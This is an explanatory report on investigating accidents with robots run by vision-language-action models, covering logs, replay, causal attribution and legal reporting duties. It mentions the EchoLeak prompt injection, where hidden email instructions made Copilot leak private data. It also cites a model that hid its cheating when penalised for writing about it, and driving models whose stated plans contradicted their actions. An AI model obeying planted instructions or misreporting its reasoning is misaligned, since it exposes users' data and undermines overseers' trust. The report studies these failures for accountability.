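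Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data even if the user did nothing. Public accounts explained what had happened but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that to find out which, investigators would need the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the record of changes to its defences.

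### An incident as a trajectory

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) draw on 23 experts to extend this work to attacks on agents. They argue that a report should describe an agent incident as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and interactions that led to the harm. A single input and output may reveal little if the problem began twenty steps earlier.

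The list has 17 elements, some of them in pairs that compare the design with what happened. Investigators would record how much autonomy the agent was supposed to have and how much it exercised, which tools it could use and which it used, and which other agents it could call on and which took part. They would also record the delegation chain, meaning who or what originally gave the task and who or what passed it on.

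These pairs suit robots well. A company may advertise a home robot as autonomous while a remote operator controls it during difficult moments, so an investigator needs to know who was in control when the pan moved. The delegation chain could run from the person who asked for the table to be cleared, through a planner on a server, to the VLA.

The paper also points out that a robot can fail even when every component works as expected. Suppose the planner sensibly decides to take the pan to the sink, the VLA takes a short route past the guest, and the safety controller detects no excessive force. An investigator who examined each component separately might find nothing wrong. The trajectory would show that none of the three was responsible for keeping hot metal away from people.

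The proposal leaves some practical questions open, including how much activity to log before and after an incident. Another concern in the proposal is that a compromised agent could tamper with its own logs. A separate recorder with a one-way connection, like the hardware version of the ethical black box, would help because the robot's software could not change data it had already sent, though it could still send false data.

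### Why a robot is harder to investigate than a software agent

To apply the four cognitive errors, investigators must be able to tell observation, understanding, decision and action apart. With a software agent, they can often look at the text it read, the plan it wrote and the command it sent. With a VLA that turns images directly into movements, they may have only the images and the action chunk. A model that missed the hand could output the same chunk as one that detected it but chose a bad route. To tell which happened, researchers have to examine the model's internals or run it again with changed inputs.

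Robots also have bodies, which neither agent framework mentions. One could treat the arm as a tool, with calibration as its version and joint positions as its state. That covers a surprising amount, but a log of tool calls would still not show how hard the gripper pressed or how far a worn joint overshot.

Timing is the bigger omission, because a short delay that rarely matters when an agent books a flight can be dangerous when a robot arm is moving near a person. Ezell and colleagues ask for timestamps, and Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge delays and inconsistent clocks as a technical challenge, but one timestamp per action isn't enough for a robot. An investigator has to know when the camera took the image, when the model finished the chunk and when the arm carried out each step. Without these times, the investigator could mistake a correct response to an old image for a bad response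 to a current one.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe a further difficulty, the "semantic gap". A log may show that an agent clicked on a region of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve". The gap is wider for a robot, whose raw log might contain thousands of joint angles and no entry for "moved the pan towards the guest". Someone has to reconstruct the action from the angles and images, and a good reporting system would keep the raw data so that others could check the result.

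### Whether a model's written reasoning is reliable evidence

Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, in ordinary language before they act. If the robot had written "the pan is hot, so I will go around the guest" just before the swing, an investigator would naturally want to rely on it, because it looks like a quick way to explain what happened.

Many VLAs don't write a plan before they act. *Do What You Say* (2025) contrasts these ordinary VLAs with reasoning VLAs, which do. It defines a "faithfulness gap" in reasoning VLAs as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome of the movements.

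*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) measures how well driving models' words match their actions. The models describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and produce a path for the car. The researchers trained six versions and tested them on about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each of these outputs fitted the others. On a sample of 100 cases, it agreed with the majority of human judges 87 to 95% of the time.

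The whole account was consistent in only 25 to 61% of cases, depending on the version. The path matched the written justification in 38 to 71% of cases, and the description matched the scene in 46 to 77%. The version with the most accurate paths was fully consistent in only 43% of cases, so better driving did not guarantee a more consistent account.

The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. In one, a version trained only for accurate driving wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving VLA, wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. The best model's text and path were both appropriate and properly linked in 7.6% of the scenes (about five). Edited images are unfamiliar to these models, so this result is weak evidence about normal driving. But accidents often happen in unusual situations,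 where investigators would most want to trust the text.

Even an explanation that matches a robot's action can be unreliable because, as Foutter and colleagues explain, the model can compute the action without using the text. *Fast ECoT* (2025) tests for this by making a robot model act after only some of its written reasoning steps. If the action hardly changes without the later steps, they probably had little influence. The influence was generally weaker in a faster version that writes its reasoning and moves at the same time, probably because the text lags behind the movement. Robot makers have good reason to want this speed, so the most practical designs may also produce the least trustworthy explanations.

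Training can make a model's reasoning text less reliable. Ezell and colleagues, who want investigators to have this text, cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. Similarly, a robot maker that trained its VLA to produce reassuring explanations might change the explanations without making the robot's movements safer.

Explanations that a robot gives after the event deserve even more caution. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues argue in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that investigators should not accept a robot's account without question. They worry that judges may trust a robot that speaks fluently more than a human witness, and that challenging its account could require an expert whom an injured person can't afford. Winfield and Jirotka, who co-wrote the paper, suggest in their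 own draft standard using the black box to help robots explain themselves.

The text is still worth saving because it takes up almost no space compared with video. If it mentions a hand that is visible in the camera image, the model probably had information about the hand, so a simple failure to detect it is less likely. If it doesn't mention the hand, the investigator learns much less, because the text may omit things that affect the model's movements. If the text describes a path around the guest but the action chunk goes straight through, the fault probably lies somewhere between the written plan and the movement.

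Foutter and colleagues describe a stronger check: change the text and see what the model does. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" and the car still goes straight, the words were not controlling it. An investigator could run this check on the robot's plan for the pan, but only if the maker had kept the exact model and the inputs it received.

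## Finding out why the model failed by replaying the event

To test a suspected cause, an investigator can change one thing, run the model again and see whether the accident still happens. If the robot swings the hot pan into the person's hand with yesterday's update installed, but goes around the hand without the update, then the update was a cause of the accident. But the investigator first has to reproduce the original swing, which takes more than a copy of the model.

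There are three ways to replay an event. Sending the recorded motor commands to a robot or a simulator tests the arm and the physics but leaves out the model. Feeding the recorded images back into the model shows whether it produces the same action chunk. In a closed-loop run, the model controls a robot in a simulated copy of the kitchen, and each movement changes the next image. Only a closed-loop run can show whether a different model would have avoided the burn, because once the arm moves differently, the recorded images no longer match its position.

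### What a replay needs

The model's weights do not fully determine how the robot moves. Many VLAs output each movement as a number on a standard scale, and a separate settings file converts it into physical units. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, writes the conversion as

*a*ᵢ = *q*₀₁,ᵢ + *z*ᵢ (*q*₉₉,ᵢ − *q*₀₁,ᵢ)

where *z*ᵢ is the model's output for one direction of movement, and *q*₀₁,ᵢ and *q*₉₉,ᵢ are the low and high ends of that movement's range in the training data. If the range is −10 to 10 centimetres, an output of 0.75 means 5 centimetres. With a file whose range is −20 to 20, the same output means 10.

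Tai swapped in a conversion file from a related dataset and replayed recorded demonstrations in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one group of tasks, successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2, although the numbers going into the conversion were the same. A company that archived the model's weights but lost the correct conversion file could easily replay the wrong movement.

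The same experiment shows that replay can be unreliable even with the right file. Tai started with 30 demonstrations in each of four groups of tasks and kept only those that still succeeded when replayed correctly, which left between 23 and 28 per group. In the worst group, nearly a quarter of the replays failed although nobody had changed anything.

Timing matters in a replay because the parts of a robot run at different speeds. In *Retriever*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose cameras take 30 images a second, whose VLA runs about twice a second and whose controller sends 200 commands a second. To replay a run, they log which inputs each part used, when it ran, when its output took effect, what the software did if a part fell behind, and either the random seeds or the model's raw outputs. They prove that this log is enough to reproduce the outputs however the computer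 schedules the work, provided the software is deterministic and starts from the same state.

Their test used a simulated bouncing ball. All 100 runs were identical, while ordinary message passing gave varied results when the researchers added timing jitter. The test did not involve an accident or a VLA, and the guarantee does not cover small numerical differences inside graphics processors.

Replaying the raw outputs reproduces what happened, but it can't show what the model would have done with a clearer image. To find that out, an investigator has to run the model, and for many VLAs this requires the random noise from which the action chunk started. *vla.cpp* (2026) gives the usual refinement step:

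*X*ᵏ⁺¹ = *X*ᵏ + (*τ*ₖ₊₁ − *τ*ₖ) *v*(*X*ᵏ, *τ*ₖ, *C*, *s*)

*X*⁰ is the noise, *C* is the model's internal summary of its observations, *s* is the robot's state, the *τ* terms are a fixed schedule, and *v* is the function the model has learned. Nothing in the equation is random after *X*⁰, so the same noise and inputs should give the same chunk.

If nobody saved the noise, each run uses new random noise and can produce a different motion. An investigator could still generate 1,000 chunks and count how many would hit the hand. That count may be more useful for deciding on a recall than an exact replay of the original swing, because it estimates how dangerous the model is in that situation.

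### Why two runs can still diverge

Even with the same noise, a model may give slightly different answers on two computers. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total, and the order may differ between chips. In *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026), between 2.5% and 8% of 10,240 action codes for robot images changed when the model ran on a different type of Nvidia processor.

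Such differences can grow when each output feeds into the next. *Action Forcing* (2026) compared videos that a model generated with identical weights and seeds on different processors. The first chunks were nearly the same, but by the eighth, the difference was about 30 times larger. The model doesn't control a robot, but a robot's movements similarly affect the next images it receives.

Running the planner on a company's server adds another source of variation. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes with the number of other customers. An analysis by Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), identifies changing batch size as the main reason hosted language models give different answers to the same input. Du and Chen, whose method for dividing responsibility is discussed below, had to run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server to make them exact.

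Delay also changes the outcome. In a set-down task in *VLALagBench* (2026), π0.5, a later version of π0, succeeded 51.5% of the time when it computed a new chunk every five steps with no delay, and 70.0% of the time when it computed one at every step, despite a delay of 50 milliseconds. An investigator who runs the right model on the wrong schedule is therefore testing a system that behaves differently from the one that failed. *DEFLECT* (2026) shows a real robot releasing pellets where a vial had been, because the chunk came from an older image. If the replay removed the delay, the pellets might well land in the vial, and the investigator would not see the failure.

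Contact between objects is especially hard to reproduce because a tiny difference in position can decide whether a pan slips in the gripper. According to *GPUSimBench* (2026), rounding can change the order in which a simulator handles contacts, and the effects build up over a long run. *PhysLDM* (2026) adds that the motion of soft objects can amplify otherwise harmless rounding into a visibly different result.

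Exact replay is possible if the original event also took place in a simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes software that rebuilds a simulated episode bit for bit from its seed and recorded commands, then changes one physical setting, such as the mass of an object. This can reveal failures caused by how the simulator handles contact. In a real kitchen, nobody knows the exact friction of the pan's handle, so an investigator would have to check whether the conclusion holds across a range of plausible values.

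Replaying an event in a simulator that is itself a learned model requires extra caution. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) found that such simulators tend to predict success for attempts that actually fail, which could make a dangerous robot look safe.

A replay can be useful without matching the original run exactly. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) separates bit-for-bit agreement from weaker standards, such as the same outcome in each run or the same overall success rate. For a real accident, the best a replay can achieve is often a similar rate of dangerous movements. That is enough to compare two versions of a model, but not to prove what a particular internal component did during one movement.

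### What a model encodes and what caused one failure

Researchers can often find out what information a model holds by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts, say, which object the instruction named. But a model can hold information and hardly use it. If a probe showed that information about the hand was present in the VLA just before the swing, that would not be enough to conclude that perception worked and the fault lay elsewhere.

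Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show this in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object, for example barbecue sauce instead of tomato sauce. In LIBERO, π0.5 still went for the old object in 86.5% of trials and for the new one in only 13.0%. On a real robot in six scenes, the figures were 80.8% and 10.8%. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 did even worse on the real robot, at 94.2% and 4.2%. Yet probes on both models identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

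A stronger kind of experiment is to block part of the model and observe what the robot does. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut off access to the images or the text while the model was generating movements, and ran 200 simulated episodes for each group of tasks. Without the images, π0.5 succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. Without the text, π0.5 still succeeded in more than 96% of episodes in three of the four groups, while OpenVLA failed every time. These results show what each model generally depends on, but they don't explain why a particular robot moved a pan towards a person.

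Most research on the inside of models looks for patterns across many inputs, whereas an investigator needs to know which components caused one failure, and to what degree. In *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, Ko (2026) calls this difference the concept-malfunction gap. The position paper, presented at a robotics workshop in November, uses the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of a cause.

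### When a component counts as a cause

The simple test in why-because analysis, whether the accident would have happened anyway, fails when there is a backup cause. In a standard example that Ko repeats, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so the test implies that her throw didn't cause the break. The remedy is to remove Suzy's throw but still assume that Billy's rock misses, as it actually did. The bottle then survives, which shows that her throw caused the break.

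Applied to a robot, *X* is the set of suspected components and *x* is what they did in the actual run. *φ* is the incident, such as the gripper coming too close to a hand. *X* = *x* is an actual cause of *φ* if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and *φ* both occurred.
2. There is another value *x*′ for the suspected components, and a (possibly empty) set *W* of other components, such that the incident does not occur when *X* takes the value *x*′ and *W* stays at its actual values *w*\*.
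3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

In symbols, the second condition is

(*M*, *u*) ⊨ [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*\*] ¬*φ*

Here *M* is the policy (the model controlling the robot) and the simulator together, and *u* is the starting state, the random seed and the instruction. The formula means that if someone makes the changes in square brackets and reruns everything, the incident does not happen.

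The degree of responsibility measures how much else has to stay fixed before a component makes a difference:

responsibility = 1 / *k*, where *k* is the smallest possible value of |*X*| + |*W*|

The bars mean the number of components in the set. A component that could have prevented the incident by itself has responsibility 1. A component that could have prevented it only with one backup held fixed has responsibility 1/2, and one that needs ten backups held fixed has 1/11. A component that belongs to no actual cause has 0. These numbers are not shares of blame and don't have to add up to 1.

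Ko then sets four requirements for a sound test. It must allow changes at any moment in the run, use only values that the model could produce, search for the backups that mattered in this incident, and check whether the incident itself still happens by the end of the run. None of the six families of existing methods that Ko reviews meets all four.

### A robot that fails to brake

To show what goes wrong, Ko simulates a robot that drives towards a person 2 metres away at 1 metre per second. The incident occurs if the robot comes within 0.3 metres. Its policy sets the acceleration at each moment *t* to

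*a*ₜ = −2*h*ₜ(1 − *s*ₜ) + *g*ₜ, with *g*ₜ = 4 max(0, 1 − *v*ₜ)

The hazard signal *h* is 1 when a person is in view, and it triggers braking. The suppressor *s* blocks braking while the robot has a task. The drive *g* speeds the robot up whenever its speed *v* falls below 1 metre per second. By design, the suppressor is always on (*s* = 1), so the braking term is zero. The robot never slows down, so the drive never activates. After 1.7 seconds, the robot has travelled 1.7 metres and is too close to the person.

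A sound method should identify the suppressor as the cause of the failure. The hazard signal worked. The drive was idle throughout, but it is a backup that would have undone any braking.

| Change to the run | What the robot does | When it comes too close |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continues at 1 m/s | 1.7 s |
| Hide the person from the camera | Continues at 1 m/s | 1.7 s |
| Switch the suppressor off for the first step only | Brakes briefly, then speeds up again | 1.8 s |
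| Switch the suppressor off throughout | Slows to 0.5 m/s | 3.3 s |
| Switch the suppressor off throughout and hold the drive at zero | Stops after about a quarter of a metre | Never |

A probe finds that the hazard signal is active, so the model registered the person, but this doesn't explain why it failed to brake. Hiding the person in the replay doesn't change the model's behavior, because the suppressor was blocking the braking anyway. An investigator might wrongly conclude from this that seeing the person was irrelevant to the accident.

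In activation patching, an investigator replaces one of the model's internal values and observes the effect. Checking only the next command can make a change look more effective than it is. If the investigator switches the suppressor off for one step, the next command brakes the robot at 2 metres per second squared, but in the full run the drive restores the speed and the incident still happens a tenth of a second later.

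Switching the suppressor off for the whole run is misleading in a different way. The robot slows to *v* = 0.5, where braking and drive cancel out (−2 + 4(1 − *v*) = 0), and still reaches the person after 3.3 seconds. The investigator would conclude that the suppressor wasn't at fault and might well blame the drive, which did nothing in the actual accident. Turning the suppressor down partway (steering) fails too, because the robot then settles at an even higher speed.

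Only the last row identifies the suppressor. The drive was at zero in the real run, so the definition allows the investigator to hold it there, and the robot then stops when the suppressor is removed. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause, with responsibility 1/2 because *X* and *W* each contain one component.

Ko acknowledges a weakness in this verdict. The test that identifies the suppressor relies on a slow robot with an idle drive, which could never occur under this policy because the drive always responds to low speed. A good report would also include the 3.3-second result, because whoever repairs the robot needs to know that fixing the suppressor alone would not have protected the person.

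The paper contains no experiment on a real robot model, and it assumes a faithful, deterministic simulator. Its toy policy has three components with known roles, while a VLA may have millions of internal features. Ko lists what is missing: a way to find candidate faults, proof that a changed internal value could occur naturally, a faster search for backups, and models with planted faults to test the method on. Jiang and colleagues have made a start on finding candidate faults. They translate a model's intermediate activity into predicted movements, which shows where a changed instruction has an effect but not whether the movement heads for the right object.

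### What failures look like from outside

Investigators can learn a lot without looking inside the model, because different faults leave different traces in the robot's movements. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) ran three robot policies in simulation. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy were each tested on pushing a T-shaped block into position for 200 episodes, and succeeded 56.5% and 58% of the time. ACT was tested on passing a cube between two arms for 50 episodes, and succeeded 62% of the time. All three policies are small and receive no instruction in these tasks, so they are better described as relatives of VLAs than as VLAs themselves.

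Gupta then checked which features of the motor commands separated failed episodes from successful ones, using 100 episodes for each policy on the block task and 50 on the cube task. In the table, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance.

| Feature of the commands | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the movement reverses direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
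| Jerkiness | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

VQ-BeT selects movements from a fixed set, so its failures tend to be jerky. Diffusion Policy refines noise into smooth movements, and when it fails it often stalls. An alarm that detects jerky movement could therefore work for one policy and be useless for another. However, ACT performed a different task, so some of the differences may come from the task.

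The results for speed don't justify removing robots' speed limits. Gupta measured whether the robot completed its task, not whether it could have hurt anyone, and a faster arm hits harder. The reversal rate covers the whole episode, and a robot may start to move back and forth because it has already failed, so a high rate is a symptom that may be of little help in finding the cause.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) started from known causes. They either turned a camera's image black or froze it, so that the model kept receiving the same picture, and compared how π0.5 and GR00T moved a simulated arm in LIBERO. The table shows the results when the wrist camera failed at the start, as percentages of 150 episodes for each combination.

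| Outcome | π0.5, black | π0.5, frozen | GR00T, black | GR00T, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 21.3% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Sustained force above 100 newtons | 0% | 36.0% | 3.3% | 28.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 38.0% | 3.3% | 82.0% |

Both faults ruined the task, but the frozen image was far more dangerous. With π0.5, the arm moved other objects by more than 2 centimetres in 42.7% of episodes when the image was frozen, compared with 5.3% when it was black. With the frozen image, the commands closely followed the normal ones for the first 20 steps, or one second, but two or three seconds later they pointed in unrelated directions.

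A black image caused more dropped objects if the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed. The drop rates were 4.0% for π0.5 and 6.7% for GR00T, and they rose to 28.7% and 42.7% in versions trained without data on the robot's own position. If the robot is holding a hot pan, dropping it could be the worse failure.

The researchers also ran π0.5 on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine when the camera overlooking the scene went black, five when that camera froze, and none when the wrist camera went black or froze. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the robot touched something it shouldn't have. The pattern of extreme joint positions seen in simulation did not appear consistently on the real arm, and ten trials are too few to settle why.

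A replay that tests a repair should measure contact with other objects as well as task success. When the researchers tried one way to compensate for a blacked-out scene camera, the success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of episodes in which the arm disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%.

These experiments suggest which signals an investigator would need to tell the faults apart.

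| Possible fault | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Frozen image | Identical images in a row, as the model received them, while the joint positions change |
| Black image | Black images as the model received them, and gripper commands that switch between open and closed |
| Late action chunk | A long gap between the time of the image and the time the arm started the chunk |
| Hesitant or oscillating model | Every motor command, with frequent reversals of direction |
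| Wrong conversion file | Model outputs that don't match the commands once the correct file converts them |
| Worn joint | Measured positions that differ from the commanded ones |

The recorder must store the images that the model receives. If it stores the camera's own video instead, it could miss a frozen image, because the camera may work perfectly while the connection to the model stalls. Counting reversals would also require far more frequent motor readings than the draft standard for the ethical black box suggests.

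### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Several machines, models and people can also contribute to the same accident. Du and Chen designed Audita to work out how much each contributed. It uses the same measure of responsibility as Ko but applies it to the messages between agents, which are far fewer and easier to record than the components inside a model.

In Audita, each agent signs its commands with a digital key, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends. The system seals the messages in a record that shows any later change. After an accident, Audita first discards commands that didn't affect the outcome, such as an order that a robot never carried out. It then looks for the smallest sets of commands or omissions that changed the outcome, and checks each set by replaying the event without it.

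Suppose two controllers each command a press to close on a worker's hand, and either command alone would have caused the injury. Preventing it requires removing both commands, so the smallest cause contains two commands and each controller gets a responsibility score of 1/2. A supervisor who should have ordered a stop and didn't can also be responsible. Audita reports separately whether an agent broke one of its registered duties, so an agent that followed them all may have contributed to an accident without being at fault.

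In one test, teams of language models worked on school maths problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In at least 95% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, and a method that names only one culprit can't represent that.

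Audita made no errors on simulated robot accidents. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, it correctly assigned responsibility to nobody, while the language models named someone every time, even when the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. The correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses and from exact reruns of the same simulator. The perfect score therefore shows that the software computes what it should, but not that a court or an injured worker would divide responsibility in the same way.

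The tampering tests are more informative. Forged messages led to blame for an innocent agent in all 450 attempts when the log was unsigned, but they did not change the verdict when it was signed. Deleting messages made the result less certain, and Audita flagged every deletion. In all 600 attempts, an insider with a valid key could still arrange events so that a rule-abiding agent really contributed to the harm, but Audita never found that agent at fault.

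Audita depends heavily on replay. On 184 logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1% for language models. It also uses only recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, the method missed some of the responsibility but did not assign it to anyone else. In a kitchen, a person might nudge the pan or wave the robot on without sending a message.

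The choice of duties matters even more. When Du and Chen changed only the rules agents were supposed to follow, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes those rules, possibly the robot maker, will strongly influence who is found at fault.

Computing time is another limit. Audita can check about eight candidate causes in a second, but each additional one doubles the time, so 30 would take about seven weeks. This kind of exhaustive search would be impractical for the millions of features inside a VLA. Du and Chen have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

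### What an investigator can establish today

In the pan case, an investigator with good records could learn a fair amount with existing methods. The images and timestamps would show whether the model was working from an old picture, and the joint readings would show whether the arm followed the model's commands. To test the update's effect, the investigator could give the old and new versions the same recorded input and draw 1,000 action chunks from each. If 2 of the old version's chunks reached the hand and 150 of the new version's did, the update had made that situation much more dangerous.

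An investigator can make this comparison without simulating the kitchen or understanding the model's internals, but it covers only one moment. The old version might have taken a different route earlier and never brought the pan near the hand, or it might have hit something else. To find out, the investigator would need closed-loop runs, whose results depend on how well the simulator represents the pan, the gripper and the person. A person's reaction is particularly hard to simulate, because someone who sees a robot arm approaching may pull back or freeze.

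Nobody appears to have reliably identified the internal components that caused a real accident involving a full-sized VLA. The robot maker may not need to know them to act, since it can restore the old version, retrain the model or add a rule about hot objects, and then test the change on the same inputs. But if it doesn't know which part of the model failed, it can't be sure that the same fault won't reappear with a kettle instead of a pan.

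## Which events should trigger a report

An investigator can replay an accident only if someone has reported it or kept its data. Whether anyone must report it depends heavily on the country and the kind of harm. Seven events show how much the rules differ: a worker is admitted to hospital, a humanoid kicks a child at a show, a robot drops an object that hits nobody, the safety controller halts an unexpected movement, a teleoperator takes over to prevent harm, emergency stops rise across a fleet after an update, and someone hijacks a robot remotely.

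### The June 2026 kick and similar accidents

In June 2026 a humanoid robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-western China, when its spinning kick hit a boy in the stomach. The boy crouched on the ground in pain, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article on robot accidents in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). Many children were watching nearby, and there was no solid barrier. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1, which weighs roughly 70 pounds, and says the boy was not seriously injured.

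It is unclear what was controlling the robot. The boy's parents said that staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. That is plausible, because operators of such shows commonly use a remote control. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a VLA generated the kick.

The Urumqi accident was one of several. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls. The accident drew wide attention only nine months later, and by then the family had repeatedly asked for the operator's training records and not received them. In February 2026 a humanoid robot in Chengdu left its planned path and knocked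 over an elderly spectator, causing bruises.

胡 (2026), in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article in the business newspaper Yicai, describes an accident in Linyi in March. A boy climbed over a safety line and a robot's leg hit him during a martial arts routine. The rental company said the robot could not promptly break off a routine once it had received the command. 母 (2026), in *机器人双节“上岗”成流量担当*, a Beijing Daily article, describes a case in Hunan where a dancing robot walked towards the audience, toppled over and cut the nose of a woman who was shielding her four-year-old daughter. The article also describes a near miss in Beijing, where a customer who didn't know the controls made a robot dog leap suddenly. The children at the fence jumped back, and nobody was hurt.

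Most of these accidents could have happened with a simple pre-programmed machine, and better barriers would have prevented several of them. But a VLA would make it harder for staff to judge a safe distance, because they couldn't predict the robot's next movement from a rehearsal.

### What Chinese law requires

China does not appear to have an accident-reporting rule specifically for humanoid or service robots. Fang Bin, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told 母 that no specific rules yet define safety and responsibility for these robots. Experts cited by 中国新闻周刊 want accident reporting to be mandatory for robots in shopping centres, tourist sites and schools.

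A general duty for consumer products may apply. 河北省市场监管局's *河北省消费品生产企业召回指南（征求意见稿）* (2020), a draft guide from Hebei province's market regulator, restates it. Companies that make, sell, rent out or repair consumer products must tell the provincial regulator within two working days if they discover that a product has caused, or may cause, death, serious injury or major property loss. Because the duty includes products that "may cause" such harm, a company could have to report a near miss. It also covers rental firms, and many performing robots are hired.

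It is unclear whether a performing robot counts as a consumer product. The national rule behind the guide, 国家市场监督管理总局's *消费品召回管理暂行规定* (2019), defines consumer products as those that consumers buy or use for daily life. Rental platforms offer humanoids for birthday parties and weddings as well as commercial events. The rule might therefore cover a robot that a family hires for a birthday but not an identical one at an amusement park. It also targets defects common to a batch, model or category of product. A flawed VLA update would fit that description well, but one operator's mistake would not.

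In August 2026 a development zone in Beijing gave three companies the first permits under a pilot scheme for robot performances. The companies must register every show on a regulator's platform, provide a trained safety officer, and share the robot's running status in real time, according to *具身机器人演出有了“入场凭证”* (2026) in the overseas edition of People's Daily. The article doesn't mention a duty to report accidents, though officials watching the live data might not have to wait for a report.

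China is also giving humanoids digital IDs, which already cover 28,000 robots from more than 100 manufacturers, according to humanoid.guide's *China assigns humanoid robot digital IDs for safety tracking*. The IDs would help an investigator trace a robot after an accident, but they don't create a duty to report the accident.

### Seven events under the current rules

The answers in the table are for December 2026. The first event happens in a warehouse and the second at a public show, while the other five involve home robots. None of the robots is a vehicle or a medical device.

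A company may also have to report if an event leads it to believe that its consumer product is dangerous. The report is due within 24 hours in the United States, within two working days in China, and immediately in the EU. The table lists this as the dangerous-product duty.

| Event | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admits an injured worker for treatment | Employer, to OSHA, within 24 hours | Employer, to the national workplace authority, if and when national rules require it | No robot-specific duty; general workplace rules may apply |
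| Humanoid kicks a child at a show, without serious injury | Probably nobody; dangerous-product duty only if the robot is a consumer product | Probably nobody, for the same reason | Probably nobody, for the same reason |
| Robot drops an object that hits nobody | Nobody, unless the dangerous-product duty applies | Nobody, unless the dangerous-product duty applies | Nobody, unless the dangerous-product duty applies |
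| Safety controller halts an unexpected movement | Same as for the dropped object | Same as for the dropped object | Same as for the dropped object |
| Teleoperator takes over to prevent harm | Same as for the dropped object | Same as for the dropped object | Same as for the dropped object |
| Emergency stops rise across a fleet after an update | Maker, to the CPSC, if the rise points to a dangerous defect; otherwise nobody | Maker, to national authorities, if it concludes that the robot is dangerous; otherwise nobody | Maker or seller, to the provincial regulator, if the fault may cause serious injury; otherwise nobody |
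| Intruder takes control of a robot remotely | No general duty on the maker, unless the dangerous-product duty applies | Maker, to a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, within 24 hours, with more detail within 72 | Dangerous-product duty; general cybersecurity rules may also apply |

The laws on AI models add little, and would matter mainly if a very large model had planned the movement that injured the worker.

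Only the hospital admission and the hijack clearly require a report anywhere, and the hijack requires one only in the EU. For the other events, reporting depends on whether the company judges its own product to be dangerous. Other owners of the robot would most need to hear about the rise in emergency stops, since their robots may be running the same update, but no fixed trigger covers the rise.

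Triggers from other fields would cover different events. A trigger for any impact with a pedestrian, like the one in the American order on automated cars, would cover the kick in Urumqi but none of the events without contact. The FDA's malfunction trigger would cover a dangerous drop or unexpected movement, but possibly not the kick, since the robot may have correctly performed a kick that an operator ordered.

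The FDA's test also doesn't settle whether the movement that the safety controller halted must be reported. The test is whether serious injury would be likely if the malfunction happened again, and a maker could argue that the controller would stop the arm again. That argument is weak unless the maker can show that the controller works almost every time. Stopping can also be dangerous when a robot is balancing. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on someone.

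Japan sets a much higher threshold. Manufacturers and importers must report fires, deaths, carbon monoxide poisoning, and injuries or illnesses that need at least 30 days of treatment, according to the economy ministry's leaflet *致企业：发生重大产品事故怎么办*. This threshold is clear, but the incident involving the boy in Urumqi would fall well below it.

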